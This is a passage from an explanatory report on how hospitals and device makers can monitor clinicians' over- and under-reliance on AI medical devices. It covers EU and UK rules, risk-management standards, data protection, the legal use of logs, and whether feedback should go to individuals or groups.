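The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their devices in use, including by collecting and evaluating user feedback, as Helsedirektoratet explains. The regulation's definition of an incident covers use error due to a device's ergonomic features. It could therefore cover radiologists reading "no flag" as "normal" because of the screen's design.

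The AI Act adds duties specific to AI, but most of them do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the rules on high-risk AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only a narrow category of devices may fall outside the high-risk class, such as some that manufacturers can certify themselves. The Act calls the manufacturer the "provider" and the hospital the "deployer".

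| Article | Duty | Who has it | Applies to AI devices from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Take measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Provider and deployer | February 2025; reworded in July 2026 |
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Provider | August 2028 |
| 14 | Enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of automation bias | Provider | August 2028 |
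| 26 | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs and report risks | Deployer | August 2028 |
| 72 | Monitor the system after sale, following a written plan | Provider | August 2028 in effect, because no device counts as high-risk under the Act before then |

Some devices may be exempt from these duties for longer. The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market in August 2028 only if its design later changes significantly. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the manufacturer can keep selling new units of the same unchanged type. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and these may include systems made for public hospitals.

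The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, and the full wording, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), covers only logs under their control. Six months is long enough to investigate a warning from a control chart, but the breast screening experiment needed up to three years of follow-up to establish which women had cancer. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months could not check whether its readers had relied on the AI when they missed a cancer that was found later.

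It is also unclear how to check compliance with the duty on automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining when overseers recognise the bias is an unsolved challenge. A radiologist could pass a quiz on what automation bias is and still accept false flags. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all received AI training, and wrong advice still misled them.

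*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act divides responsibility. The Act requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible, but the paper argues that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a manufacturer can display a warning on the screen, but it does not control how many radiologists a hospital has working at night.

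These rules may change again before they apply. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already offers equivalent protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited. It can limit the articles on logging and human oversight, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26 or post-market monitoring in Article 72.

A separate proposal to reform device law would go further by exempting medical devices from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission specifically applied them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee supported removing duplicate requirements but wanted health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea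 de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU.

### Rules and recommendations in the United Kingdom

In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require device manufacturers to run a post-market surveillance system under a written plan and to report serious incidents to the MHRA. The regulations do not cover software that is not legally a device. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports MHRA guidance that some voice products are not devices if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, or draft letters, for a clinician to review. A hospital that wants to know whether doctors read those drafts before signing them will probably have to check for itself.

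The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on future rules. The Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 65% pointed to a need for more post-market surveillance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentage does not measure general opinion. One public body wanted surveillance to include false negatives and near misses, which manufacturers could seldom identify without outcome data from hospitals.

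According to Patient Safety Learning, health professionals told the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare that a lack of AI-specific training increases the risk of automation bias. The Commission thought that governance, oversight or training might address some of the concerns better than national regulation.

The Commission's recommendations, published on 10 September 2026, include continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out each side's risk controls. HTN reports that the Commission thinks clearer contracts could keep frontline staff from carrying the whole burden after a device goes into use. The Commission also wants the MHRA to advise manufacturers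 on human factors, which HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomed in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026).

None of this is binding yet. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) promises a cross-government response but gives no date. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which carried out research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed.

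### Misplaced trust in risk-management standards

Standards give manufacturers more detailed advice than these laws do. ISO 14971, the main risk-management standard for medical devices, requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, reduce the risks and keep collecting information after the device is released. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Misplaced trust raises the probability, because it makes a wrong output more likely to lead to a wrong decision about the patient's care.

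BS/AAMI 34971, joint British and American guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, treats overtrust as a separate safety concern. The American version contributed to a newer international document, ISO/TS 24971-2. Voting on its final draft, ISO (2026), closed on 21 May 2026. The draft adds no requirements to ISO 14971 and excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI, so it would not cover a tool that drafts clinical notes.

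The draft includes use error in "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for example where a lack of transparency contributes to the error. A manufacturer should therefore consider in advance that a radiologist might misinterpret the absence of a flag. The draft also recommends including usability specialists who understand how a device's explanations can bias people's interpretation of its output. If monitoring is necessary for safety, the plan must state the methods and the data the manufacturer will collect.

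The draft presents human oversight as a way to control risk, and ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that their controls work. If a manufacturer assumes that clinicians will catch 90% of wrong outputs but they catch only 65%, 3.5 times as many will get through as it expected, and it will greatly underestimate the risk even though its figures for the device are correct. The draft suggests usability tests to check whether a means of intervention works, but records from hospitals could show whether clinicians still use it after two years.

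Under ISO 14971, manufacturers weigh a device's remaining risk against its benefits, which under-reliance can reduce. A sepsis alert has little benefit if nurses dismiss it, so a manufacturer that assumes clinicians will act on every correct alert may overstate the benefit.

### What the manufacturer and the hospital each hold

Appropriate reliance depends on the AI output, the clinician's decision and the right answer. In most arrangements these are in different hands.

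| Information | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Output, score, threshold and software version | Usually has all of it | Often has only the output |
| Clicks and viewing within the device | Has what the device records | Needs the manufacturer to share it |
| Clinician's identity, experience and shift | May have a name or code | Has it |
| Signed report or order | Seldom has it | Has it |
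| Later scans, diagnoses and deaths | Seldom has them | Has them for patients who return |
| Use of the same device elsewhere | Has it | Does not have it |

The manufacturer and the hospital must both take part in monitoring, because neither can measure appropriate reliance alone. The manufacturer can see that clinicians dismissed more alerts after an update, but it needs the hospital to find out whether those alerts were right, and the hospital may not know that an update took place.

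A hospital and a manufacturer can cooperate without exchanging clinicians' names. Suppose a hospital's experts review 200 flags and find 180 correct and 20 false. Radiologists had accepted 170 of the correct flags and 12 of the false ones. The hospital can send the manufacturer these totals and the software version. The radiologists accepted 60% of the false flags, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. If 100 hospitals each sent the same figures, 1,200 of 2,000 false flags would have been accepted, and the margin of error would shrink to about 2 percentage points. The manufacturer could then compare different screen designs.

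Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) propose in *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that physicians also send developers structured feedback as part of their routine work. They argue that physicians can spot errors that depend on the clinical context, which automated checks may miss. But a radiologist who has accepted a false flag believes it was correct, so this feedback will seldom reveal over-reliance and is better suited to explaining why physicians override a device.

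### Data protection and monitoring at work

A log entry showing that Dr A closed an alert after one second is information about Dr A as well as the patient. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital needs a lawful basis for using this information and has to tell staff the purpose. It should collect only the data it needs for that purpose and keep them only as long as it needs them. Consent is a poor lawful basis because employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk to clinicians, but the GDPR still applies if someone can link the codes back to people.

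The AI Act leaves these protections in place. A hospital that keeps device logs because Article 26 requires it to would have to justify separately any use of them to assess staff.

Article 26 also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The notice concerns the AI system, so a hospital might announce its new stroke software without mentioning that it will also record how each radiologist responds to the flags. GDPR would then protect the radiologists better. Member states and collective agreements can give workers stronger rights under Article 2 of the Act, whose amended text appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

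The monitoring software may itself come under the Act. The Act's high-risk employment category includes AI systems that evaluate workers' performance, and the rules for that category apply from 2 December 2027. A control chart of override rates is probably too simple to count as AI, but a hospital that trained a model to rank its doctors by how carefully they check AI output could have to meet the high-risk rules for that model.

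HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law in the United States, protects patients' information but gives clinicians little control over records of their own work. Clinicians' protection depends more on state law, contracts and the hospital's policies.

### Logs in discipline and litigation

A hospital that disciplines clinicians based on these logs risks punishing careful ones. Suppose it has 40 radiologists who each receive 20 flags a month, a tenth of them false. Thirty-eight radiologists are careful and accept 20% of false flags, while the other two accept half. After three months, each has seen about six false flags. If the hospital investigates everyone who accepted at least three, it will on average investigate about four careful radiologists and one of the two careless ones.

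More data make the rule much fairer. After a year, each radiologist will have seen about 24 false flags. If the hospital investigates only radiologists who accepted at least ten of them, it will usually catch both careless radiologists, and will single out a careful one only about once every two years. But experts would have to check all 9,600 flags to find the false ones, which would take 800 hours at five minutes each. The hospital would also need to allow for difficult scans and night shifts before blaming anyone.

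In a lawsuit, the same log could help either side. In the invented case described earlier, Dr A scrolled through the arteries for more than two minutes, which suggests a serious attempt to read the scan and would help the defence. A signature four seconds after the flag appeared would help the patient's lawyers. Lawyers on both sides would have to deal with the error in the device's clock.

A recorded first judgement could also help or harm a clinician in court. The mock-jury experiments suggest that jurors are more lenient if a radiologist reads a scan independently before seeing the AI's result. But if the radiologist's first answer was right and the final one wrong, the record shows that they abandoned a correct diagnosis.

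A record labelled as a safety record may still be used in court. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects certain analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but not the original medical records. A hospital's analysis of its override rates might therefore be privileged even though the underlying log is not. In England, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, has published guidance on indemnity and liability for AI. Hospitals should settle these questions before they start recording, because clinicians can't make an informed decision about taking part without knowing who may later obtain the data.

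### How monitoring may change behaviour

Clinicians who know they are being monitored may check AI output more carefully, but they may also learn to improve their figures without improving care. If the hospital counts how often they open the evidence, they can open it and sign without reading. They can also reject a few doubtful flags to lower an agreement rate that the hospital considers too high, but some of those flags will be right, so care could get worse.

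Penda's experience suggests that some of the improvement can be real. Clinicians left fewer red warnings unresolved once they knew how they compared with colleagues, and independent physicians found fewer errors by clinicians who saw the warnings. But Penda had also improved the software and coached staff, so the comparison with colleagues may have contributed little.

A hospital can limit this kind of gaming by judging success on something clinicians can't easily adjust, such as an expert's rereading of a random sample. It can also compare clinicians' behaviour before and after announcing the monitoring. If review times double in the week of the announcement and return to normal a month later, the effect of being watched was probably temporary. Secret monitoring would avoid the problem, but it would conflict with the duty to inform staff and make them less likely to trust the hospital with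 their data.

### Individual feedback or group reports

The case for individual feedback is that a department's average can hide the clinicians who most need help. If nine radiologists reject most false flags and a tenth accepts all of them, retraining the whole department wastes nine people's time. The tenth may also not know that anything is wrong, because clinicians often never learn what happened to their patients.

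One reason to report on groups rather than individuals is that few clinicians see enough false flags for a reliable estimate. Another is that a table of named doctors draws attention away from causes of over-reliance such as a badly designed screen or an understaffed night shift. Clinicians who fear such a table may also stop reporting their own mistakes, and the hospital would then lose information that no log contains.

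The two positions are closer than they look. Angioni and Di Bello want hospitals to examine individual high-risk decisions but oppose using the results to discipline staff. The FAMOS study analysed individual readers, although the service shares only anonymous totals outside each hospital. A hospital could reasonably give each clinician a private report with a margin of error and examples of the cases behind it, and give managers figures for the department. It could also publish in advance who has access, how long it keeps named data and what would justify identifying someone.

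Confidentiality can't be absolute, because the hospital has to protect patients if expert review confirms that a clinician repeatedly accepts dangerous errors and private feedback has not helped. The decision to act should come from a clinical review in which the clinician can explain the cases, with the log as one piece of evidence.

Group figures also protect people only if the group is large enough. If two radiologists cover the night shift and the department publishes a night-time override rate, each can work out the other's rate by subtracting their own cases. Combining several months would not help if the same two people worked throughout, so the department would have to merge the night figures with those of another shift or withhold them.
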